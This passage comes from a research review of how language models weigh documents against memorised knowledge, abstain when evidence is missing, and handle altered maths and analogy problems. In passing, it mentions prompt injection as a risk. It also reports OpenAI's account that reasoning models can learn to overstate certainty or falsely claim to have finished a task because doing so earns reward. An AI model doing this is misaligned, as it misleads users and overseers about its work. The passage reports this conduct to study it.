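Longpre and Xie both studied the first situation, but Longpre swapped names in passages that still had clues to the old answer throughout. Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence that these clues mattered. They gave the same models both kinds of contradiction, and the models kept their original answers much more often when names were swapped. Jeripity Venkata's own experiment used only bare sentences, so it didn't test coherence. The second situation covers Xie's finding that a supporting passage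 strengthens the original answer, and the third covers the task effects in *Task Matters*.

Some of the disagreement remains. Jeripity Venkata says Longpre's models ignored the document 47% of the time, but Longpre and colleagues report rates from almost zero to 75%, depending on the training data and how familiar the question was. No single figure for coherence could explain that range. T5 had also learned some of its answers from the same question sets that the researchers then altered, a different kind of memory from what ChatGPT learned from the web. Clear instructions were also not enough for ChatGPT in 2023 when the passage was incoherent, or for GPT-5.2 when it was absurd, so the third situation doesn't simply override the first.

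### Facts that changed after training

A document often contradicts a model because the world has changed since the model was trained, and documents are most valuable in these cases. In ClashEval, GPT-4o correctly answered 8.8% of the questions about news from March 2024 without the article and 97.1% with it. Most of these questions were about new facts, though, and the model had no strong answer of its own that conflicted with the article. Outdated facts are harder because the model may have learned a confident answer that used to be correct, such as the name of a former president.

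It would help if models treated changeable facts differently from permanent ones. *MuLan* (2024) trained probes on several models' internal activity and found that it carries information about whether a fact can change. Successful probes don't show that a model uses this information, and studies of behaviour have given conflicting evidence. In work on the DynamicQA dataset, which Jeripity Venkata cites, models were harder to update with documents on changeable facts than on stable ones. MuLan started from the opposite expectation. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) combines the two datasets to examine this disagreement.

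Either result would make sense. Text about an office names many people who have held it, so a model might learn each name less firmly and accept a document's answer more easily. Or the name in the document might have to compete with several learned names instead of one. Jeripity Venkata looked for a related effect, using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of instability, and found none. But the test questions were mostly about stable facts, and an entry can be edited many times without the relevant fact changing.

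The document isn't always the newer source. A recent model's weights may be more up to date than a 2023 web page about the leader of a country. To choose correctly, the model has to consider the page's date and whether the fact is likely to have changed since then, and an instruction to prefer the document leaves out both.

### Why following the document is not enough

Much of the early research treated reliance on memory as the error to remove, which is right for an assistant applying a travel policy. But a model that always followed its documents would repeat misprinted doses, and anyone who could get a false page into its search results could control its answers. Sun and colleagues also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Always following memory would be no better, since GPT-4o answered only 46.7% of the ClashEval questions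 correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one.

To choose between a document and the model's own knowledge, Wu and colleagues had a model answer once with the document and once without, then kept the answer with the higher average token probability. Answers based on a document nearly always get high probabilities, so they improved the method by comparing how each answer ranked among answers produced the same way. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The rate at which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. That tradeoff is good for a drug reference with unreliable pages but would be bad for the travel policy, because the model may be very confident that dinner claims need a receipt.

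Adding an explanation to the document also has mixed effects. Sun and colleagues had an LLM expand the plausible contradictions into passages that explained why the contradictory answer was right. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% on the passage-only task, but cut it from 25.7% to 4.1% on the memory-only task. The explanation made the passage more influential even when the model was supposed to answer from memory.

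To check whether the extra length was responsible, the researchers repeated the original passage until it was as long as the version with an explanation. Repetition also improved results on the passage-only task, and it hurt results on the memory-only task less than the explanations did. But when the right response was to report both answers, a larger share of the errors gave only the passage's answer. That share rose from 32.0% to 45.7% on the task that combined passage and memory, and from 23.1% to 48.1% when there were two passages and only the contradicting one was repeated. Repeating a policy clause three times might therefore help an assistant that should follow it, but the same effect would favor an outdated clause that appears in several old emails.

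### Which explanation the results favour

When a document contradicts a learned fact, models are more likely to stick with the fact if it is well known. This fits the shallow-pattern view, which predicts that errors will follow the usual answer, especially when that answer is very common. It also fits the view that models track context but use it unreliably, because a fact that appears often in training should produce a stronger competing signal. The finding therefore doesn't help decide between the two views.

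Current models can switch between the document's answer and their own when the instruction changes, so both answers must be available to them. Qwen2.5-14B could copy implausible statements that it then failed to use. In the older models that Jin and colleagues studied, switching off a few attention heads was enough to change whether the answer followed the document or what the model had learned. Together these findings favour unreliable use of context as the main explanation, at least for simple facts stated in a short document. A flat-rate policy is more demanding because the model must apply an unfamiliar rule as well as repeat it.

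Some of the reported results still reflect how the models were tested and trained. Some experiments left it unclear whether the model should answer from the document or from memory, and some used passages that no sensible reader would trust. Longpre and colleagues nearly eliminated T5's reliance on memory by improving its training data. They did not test whether the retrained model could still reject a false document, and a model that has only learned to follow documents would fail the memory-only task.

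A decisive experiment would start with a current open-weight model and long, realistic documents on expenses, leases and medical guidelines. Researchers would record the model's answers without a document, then tell it plainly which source to use and collect the cases where it still used the wrong one. They would then check whether it could quote the relevant sentence, and copy internal activity from a successful case about one subject into a failed case about another. If the model could quote the rule and the copied activity made it apply that rule, the error was a selection failure. If it could quote the rule but no intervention made it apply the rule, and the errors clustered around rare rules, shallow pattern use would be the better explanation. The view that training causes these errors would gain the most support if further training on expenses policies alone also corrected the errors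 on leases and medical guidelines, without making the model more likely to accept a wrong dose.

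## When the source does not contain the answer

If an assistant is asked about meals and the travel policy it was given doesn't cover them, it should abstain from answering. To study this problem, some researchers check finished answers for statements the source doesn't support, while others remove the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual way to measure groundedness is to split an answer into separate claims and compare each one with the source. A scorer can then report the share of supported claims or pass only answers in which every claim is supported. The choice makes a large difference for long answers. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims has only a 54% chance of being fully supported.

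*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that uses the strict rule. Each task gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only that document. In the current edition, two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each judge whether the document supports every claim that needs support. They then judge whether the answer addresses the request, because otherwise a model could score well by writing almost nothing. For example, if a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the reply fails even though the document supports it.

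Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published scores for this edition in December 2025, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. They also tested how well models answered factual questions from memory:

| Model | Grounding in a document | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
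| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Models that are better at answering from memory aren't necessarily better at answering from a document. Gemini 3 Pro was much better than its predecessor at answering from memory but somewhat worse at answering from a document. OpenAI's o3 was slightly ahead of GPT-5 from memory but scored about half as high as GPT-5 on grounding.

The judges are a weak point. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, about 79% of which people had rated as grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human rating 76% of the time and GPT-5 72% of the time. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed more often than either, but it would never have caught an ungrounded answer. The published figures imply that Gemini caught about half of the ungrounded answers, and that GPT-5 caught about two thirds but also rejected more than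 a quarter of the grounded ones.

Scores therefore depend heavily on the judges. The first edition used the same prompts but three older judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash was its early leader with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The tracking site LLM Stats lists 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on its page *FACTS Grounding*, apparently from those older judges. The same model scored 69.9% in the second edition.

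Even with a perfect judge, claim checking would not detect omissions, which can be dangerous in medical summaries. Every request in FACTS Grounding can be answered from its document, so a high score also wouldn't show that a model notices when the answer is missing, as with a question about meals that the travel policy doesn't cover.

### Relevant text that doesn't answer the question

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished documents that answer a question from those that are only about the same subject. They defined a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. For example, a context containing only the fact that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the fact that Ali took a train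 from Paris to Marseille.

The definition doesn't require $A'$ to be true, so software can apply it without knowing the right answer. Human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of their labels. Checking whether the context contained the correct answer matched 81%. The researchers then had Gemini label three existing sets of questions. In Musique, a multi-hop set, it labelled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, even though the set's creators had supplied the passages.

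Models abstained less once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports a more worrying result for Google's smaller Gemma model, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient documents may have been harder, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text makes a model more confident.

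Making the system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the large models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of those cases. Some answers came from training, some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some combined a fact in the document with knowledge from training. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's estimate of its own accuracy to decide when it should abstain. At some settings, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 10%. The compromise suits trivia, but not questions about a company's meal allowance, which should be answered from the source rather than by guessing.

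Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, tested whether instructions could stop a model from giving false answers when its sources don't contain the answer. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of Wikipedia pages and told it to reply "Answer not found in the given context" if the pages didn't answer the question. When no page in the batch was marked as relevant, it gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Some of those batches may have contained the answer on an unmarked page, which would make the figure too high. They then added up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing the correct refusal, but the model did not improve significantly. They conclude that the solution probably requires training. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an old model when they published in December 2025, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones.

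### Does training for reasoning help?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models abstained less reliably than non-reasoning models where the two could be compared directly, even though a reasoning model has room to check whether anything is missing before it answers. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some lack necessary details. The researchers made questions of the last kind by deleting everything before the final question in school mathematics problems.

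In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, reasoning training lowered recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, by 24% on average. Recall fell even on mathematics, where the same training had improved accuracy. The models often invented the missing numbers. Longer reasoning made one of them, s1.1, more accurate, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

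Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, which helps show when the change happened. Training the model to imitate good answers and to learn from human preferences mostly improved abstention, although not on questions with missing details. Abstention then fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This fits the argument that tests and training encourage guessing, because a program that checks answers to solvable problems never rewards a model for pointing out that information is missing.

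The reasoning often expressed doubt that was absent from the final answer. That looks like a selection failure, but s1.1 was also trained to write "Wait" and criticise itself, so some of the doubt may be a product of that training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. Their description of models as fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty therefore seems too strong, because the prompt could only have helped if the models already had some ability to do so.

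Later models show that a model can both reason and abstain. For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5, also a reasoning model, did so 9% of the time. OpenAI explains the behavior as a result of training, in which a reasoning model can learn to overstate its certainty, or to lie about having completed a task, because doing so earns reward. The test is easy to interpret because the models had no chart to misread, although some questions might be guessable from their wording.

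In 2026, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal benchmark. It also reported that Astra makes fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. Neither result shows how often Astra would describe a chart that wasn't there.

### Taking the evidence away

A missing sentence in a long document is less obvious than a missing chart. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) test models on missing sentences with a method called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or provide too little information, and it cites the sentences it used. The researchers then delete the cited sentences and ask again, repeating this four times.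 In one example, a model supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the researchers deleted the sentence that stated this, the model gave the same verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

Let $a_0$ be the share of claims the model judges correctly with all the sentences present, and $a_r$ the share for which it still gives that original correct verdict after $r$ deletions. The proportion that remains is

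$$g_r=\frac{a_r}{a_0}$$

Ideally $g_1$ would be zero, because the model should switch to "not enough information" as soon as its evidence is gone. These are the results on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Accuracy with evidence | Remaining after one deletion | Remaining after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
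| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but the table doesn't support such a general claim. A Wikipedia article often states the same fact twice, so a model may have good reason to keep its verdict after one deletion. Further deletions should make little difference to a model answering from memory, yet Qwen and Gemini kept almost none of their verdicts after the fourth. Memory is a better explanation for Llama, which still kept a third of its verdicts. All four models are also small or old by the standards of 2026.

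The researchers looked for memory inside Llama as well. They recorded its internal state $h$ just before it answered, first with all the evidence ($h_0$), then after each deletion ($h_r$), and finally with no document and an instruction to use general knowledge ($h_K$). They then measured whether the deletions moved the state towards the one for general knowledge:

$$\mathrm{Dir}_r=\cos\left(h_r-h_0,\;h_K-h_0\right)$$

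A value of 1 would mean the state moved exactly in that direction. On a set of scientific claims, the average rose from 0.427 to 0.456 as sentences were deleted, and it rose more clearly on FEVER. But a prompt with fewer sentences is also more like a prompt with none, so some movement in that direction is expected. The researchers did not alter the state to see whether the verdict changed.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) removed evidence more thoroughly, by replacing it with material written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched those the judges had given with the evidence. Verdicts persisted much less often here than after a single deletion in the FEVER test.

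Software can block some unsupported answers. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts a "supported" verdict only if the model also reports that the evidence covers the whole claim. Otherwise, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This check would miss an error if the model wrongly reported full coverage.

### Why a verdict stays the same

The best clue comes from Deng and colleagues' next experiment, in which they fine-tuned two copies of Llama on FEVER claims. They trained the first in the standard way, always with the evidence present, so its training included no cases in which abstaining was right. Its accuracy rose to 96%, but 89% of its correct verdicts remained after one deletion and almost as many after four. They trained the second on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, with "not enough information" as the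 correct answer when the evidence was missing. Its accuracy was also 96%, but only 1% of its correct verdicts remained after one deletion.

Both copies started from the same weights and presumably remembered much the same facts about Queen. A model can recall a verdict from memory, but training largely determined whether it gave that verdict without evidence. The new behaviour also carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19 that were not in the training data. On those claims, at most 8% of correct verdicts remained after one deletion from the evidence. This strongly supports the view that tests and training explain the failures. The one clear drawback was lower accuracy on the climate claims when the evidence was present, at 75% compared with 84% after standard training.

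The second copy may instead have learned a shallower rule, abstaining whenever no sentence closely resembles the claim, much as BERT learned to look for shared words. Researchers could check by deleting the evidence and leaving a sentence that uses the same words without supporting the claim, such as one about another British band formed in London. They should also include documents about invented companies. A model can't have memorized the meal allowance of a company that doesn't exist, so if it gives the customary €50, it is following a common pattern.

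It also remains unclear what the training changed. The original Llama may already have represented that evidence was missing without using that information, or it may have learned to detect missing evidence only during training. Researchers could test this by looking for a signal of missing evidence in the original Llama and strengthening it without retraining. If the model then abstained on claims without evidence and kept answering the others, its earlier verdicts were selection failures that training had taught it to avoid.

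## When a familiar problem is altered

If a model works out the answer to a problem, a change that leaves the logic intact should not affect that answer, while a change to the logic should. Take a piece of school arithmetic. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Now add a detail about Sunday's kiwis:

- **Five were a bit smaller than average.** A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the answer is still 190.
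- **Oliver ate five of them.** The answer is now 185.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, asked models how many kiwis a man has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted them and answered 185. That answer would be correct if the five kiwis had been eaten, so a model can't solve both versions by always ignoring added details or always subtracting extra numbers.

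### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems that many models may have seen in training. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with blanks, then filled in the blanks to make 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models and showed them eight worked examples before each question.

They also added clauses that affect the answer to some problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24. If there is also a 25% discount on bills over $10, it costs $18. Finally, they made a set of problems in which the added clause looks relevant but isn't, as with the small kiwis.

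| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem made little difference to the strongest models, but adding an irrelevant clause lowered the accuracy of every model tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

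Reciting a memorized solution doesn't quite explain the kiwi error. A model that recited the solution to the original problem would have ignored the small kiwis and correctly answered 190. The models made their mistake by using the new information. They may have learned to find a use for every number, because nearly every number matters in the thousands of school problems they were trained on. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models also tended to treat the word "discount" as a cue to multiply, whatever the context.

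o1-preview makes the simple version of the recitation theory even less likely. It coped with two more relevant clauses almost as well as with the original problems, so it could usually adapt its solution to new conditions. It had more trouble recognising that a condition didn't matter.

### Were the drops real?

A score based on 100 problems is imprecise. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ problems correctly, the standard error is

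$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For o1-preview's 96% on the original problems, this is about two percentage points, so its drop of 3.3 points on new names and numbers could be due to chance. In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues argued that several of the reported effects were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. Let $o$ be an original problem and $x$ the same problem with only the names changed. They argue that for a true reasoner,

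$$P(x\text{ correct}\mid o\text{ correct})=1$$

because anyone who understands the problem about Oliver can also solve it about Olivia. Gemma2-9B did not meet this standard. But it is a very strict one, since a person who understands the problem will still make an occasional slip. It is also possible to solve the original problem by luck.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluates 20 models and finds a significant effect of the new versions for only eight. In its analysis, only two models appeared to rely purely on patterns from training. It also notes that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explains the drop in scores in several cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% of the calculations were right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new versions. If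 a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about two points, but Gemma2-9B's score fell by about eight. Larger numbers therefore seem to be a minor cause of the drop for that model, though they may matter more for others.

None of this explains why GPT-4o's score fell by about 32 points when irrelevant clauses were added. A better objection is that some of those clauses are ambiguous. In one problem, the task is to find how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60. o1-preview and o1-mini both subtracted the donated items and answered $39. People don't usually add an "if" for no reason, so a careful reader might also conclude that the question concerns only the remaining items. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on these problems.

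o1-preview made a less excusable error on a problem in which Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291. It had to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. It subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is last year's price.

### Later tests in mathematics

Irrelevant numbers also misled some models in 2025. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that these numbers usually led models to solve the wrong problem and sometimes to discard information they needed. Its examples include errors by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger reasoning model than o1-preview.

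People who write harder mathematics tests now often alter known problems to keep models from recalling the solutions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes doing this with olympiad problems. One Austrian problem concerned three positive numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. The new version replaces them with

$$x=a+b-c,\qquad y=b+c-a,\qquad z=c+a-b$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the sides of a triangle. In any triangle, two sides together are longer than the third, so $x$, $y$ and $z$ are still positive. The problem is logically the same but now looks like geometry. A model that fails on it may have memorised the algebra, or it may just have missed the substitution that makes the problem easy.

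*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that helps separate these possibilities. Four models retried rewritten problems that they had failed despite solving the originals, both with and without the opening of an expert's solution, cut off at the first equation. On superficial rewrites, such as those that renamed variables, a model succeeded only with the expert's opening in 90 cases and only without any opening in 28. Models did no better with the opening of their own earlier solution, translated into the new names, than with no opening.

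Unlike the models' own openings, the expert openings often committed to a particular form of solution. This suggests that the new names were only part of the difficulty and that the models also had trouble finding a plan. The 28 cases also suggest that some of the original failures were bad luck, since the same model solved the same wording on another try. For deeper changes to a problem, the expert's opening gave no significant help.

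### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of familiar tasks instead of the details. They call these counterfactual tasks, and one of them is addition in base 9. It works like ordinary addition, but uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine to carry and leaves 3 as the last digit.

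GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 but much worse in other bases, even when it wrote out its steps:

| Base | No worked examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare but closer to 10. The shallow-pattern view predicts this result. However, showing GPT-4 16 examples raised its accuracy in base 9 by about 50 points without changing any weights, so it must have been able to carry at nine fairly reliably once it had seen how. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

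They also checked whether the models had understood the new rules. In one of their 11 tasks, the knights and bishops swap places at the start of a chess game, and the model must judge whether an opening is legal. GPT-4 named the pieces' new starting squares correctly every time. But its accuracy in judging openings fell from 87.8% with the normal setup to 53.6%, when guessing would get 50%. This looks like a selection failure, because GPT-4 could state the change but seldom seemed to apply it.

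Some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician finding a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could adapt to the new conditions given enough time, but they didn't test anyone.

### Scrambled alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell did test people, using letter-string analogies, in which the solver works out a rule from one example and applies it to new letters. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people turn "i j k l" into "i j k m". The ARC-AGI puzzles are similar but use coloured grids. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most letter-string problems, and concluded that it could reason by analogy.

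Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), scrambled the alphabet because the ordinary one appears all over the internet. One of their alphabets begins "x y l k w b f z t n" and ends "p d i c s e". In this alphabet, if "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", then "p d i c" should become "p d i s", because n follows t and s follows c. GPT-3 did much worse than people on such problems.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how many letters of the alphabet were out of place and made other alphabets out of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4% and GPT-4 scored 45.2%. Altering the alphabet lowered the models' scores but had little effect on people's. GPT-4 could nearly always identify the next letter in an altered alphabet, so it could at least follow the new order. On the hardest problems,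 people scored only 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed language models' difficulty with these problems to poor counting. They argued that solving the problems requires converting each letter to its position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. When they gave GPT-4 a tool for running code, it wrote programs to find the positions, and its accuracy roughly matched that of people. They also found that 46% of its errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

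Lewis and Mitchell reply that people don't need to know that c is the 24th letter to see that s comes after it. Their argument is stronger, since GPT-4 could already find the next letter without code. The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in more than the ability to count, because Webb and colleagues told the ordinary version to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning.

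Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on grids of numbers with one missing. It scored 81.0% when the gap was in the usual place, at the bottom right, and 47.7% when the gap could be anywhere. People's accuracy did not fall. Counting is unlikely to explain this result either, but a model trained to continue text may find it easiest to fill a gap at the end.

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, published results for newer models on Webb's scrambled-alphabet problems. Some of the problems involve neighbouring letters, and others involve letters two places apart:

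| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the problems with letters two places apart. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on neighbouring letters, so some of its success came from reasoning for longer. The weaker models often failed to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. Qwen repaired only 3% of these sequences when the letters were two places apart.

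These results give little support to the claim that language models in general can't handle an unfamiliar alphabet. But all the problems used a single scrambled alphabet, and Webb and colleagues had put their problems online, so newer models may have trained on them. Long and colleagues gave no scores for the ordinary alphabet, so GLM-5.3 may be bad at these analogies in any alphabet. If it is, its score is weak evidence that it relies on familiar patterns. Using a new alphabet for every problem, and pairing each problem with the same one in the ordinary alphabet, would address both concerns.

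### None of the other answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to medicine in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*). They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. The patient's symptoms and the other options stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the right treatment should have chosen the new option.

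All six models did worse. The only two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Another possible reason is that a model with a lot of exam practice could reasonably learn to choose the closest option available. Medical exams usually ask for the best of the options given, and a good doctor may have to pick an imperfect one. The clinician left out 32 of the 100 altered questions, which suggests that removing the official answer often doesn't make all the others wrong. No doctors took the altered test, so it isn't clear how much harder it would be for them. The estimates are also rough, because with only 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1's drop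 amounts to six questions.

Even so, a drop of 38 points is large, and the habit of choosing the nearest option could endanger a real patient who needs something that isn't on the list. The models date from early 2025 or before. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a test that can generate new questions, which makes memorised answers less useful.

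### Problems nobody had solved

AI systems proved several famous results in 2026. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite, or "blow up", even when the outside force is smooth. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

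On December 2, Anthropic published a five-page proof that settles the invariant subspace problem. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to any number of dimensions, including infinitely many, and an operator turns each vector in the space into another. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the one containing only zero. An internal Anthropic model built an operator that doesn't, and a formal version of its proof passed computer checks, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

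A model can't recite a proof that doesn't exist yet. It may reuse known methods, as mathematicians do. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even with a borrowed method, somebody or something had to find and connect the steps of a complete proof. The claim that LLMs cannot reason logically, which Mirzadeh and colleagues made about 2024 models, is not credible for these systems.

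But a proof says little about how often a system is right. Suppose one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

With 10,000 attempts, this is more than 99.99%. A proof checker can then throw away the failures, so the public sees only the success. The Navier–Stokes agents worked together, so their attempts weren't independent, but the example shows how a system that is nearly always wrong could still produce a correct proof.

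Another OpenAI project gives a better idea of the success rate. In October, the company posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The model had received about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). That is about 9%, which is impressive for research problems but would be far too low for processing expense claims. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

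The employee claiming a dinner gets one answer, and no proof checker can tell her whether it matches the company's policy. Mathematical problems also state their conditions exactly, while in the problem about donated loaves the reader has to guess what the question is about.

An altered version of the invariant subspace problem would come closer to testing what she needs. Anthropic's result concerns separable spaces, in which a countable list of vectors comes arbitrarily close to every vector. In a non-separable space, the answer is the opposite. If you apply the operator repeatedly to any nonzero vector, the smallest closed subspace containing that vector and all the results is separable, so it can't fill the whole space. The operator also maps this subspace into itself. A model that had only learned the new answer for separable spaces would get this version wrong.

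### Telling the causes apart

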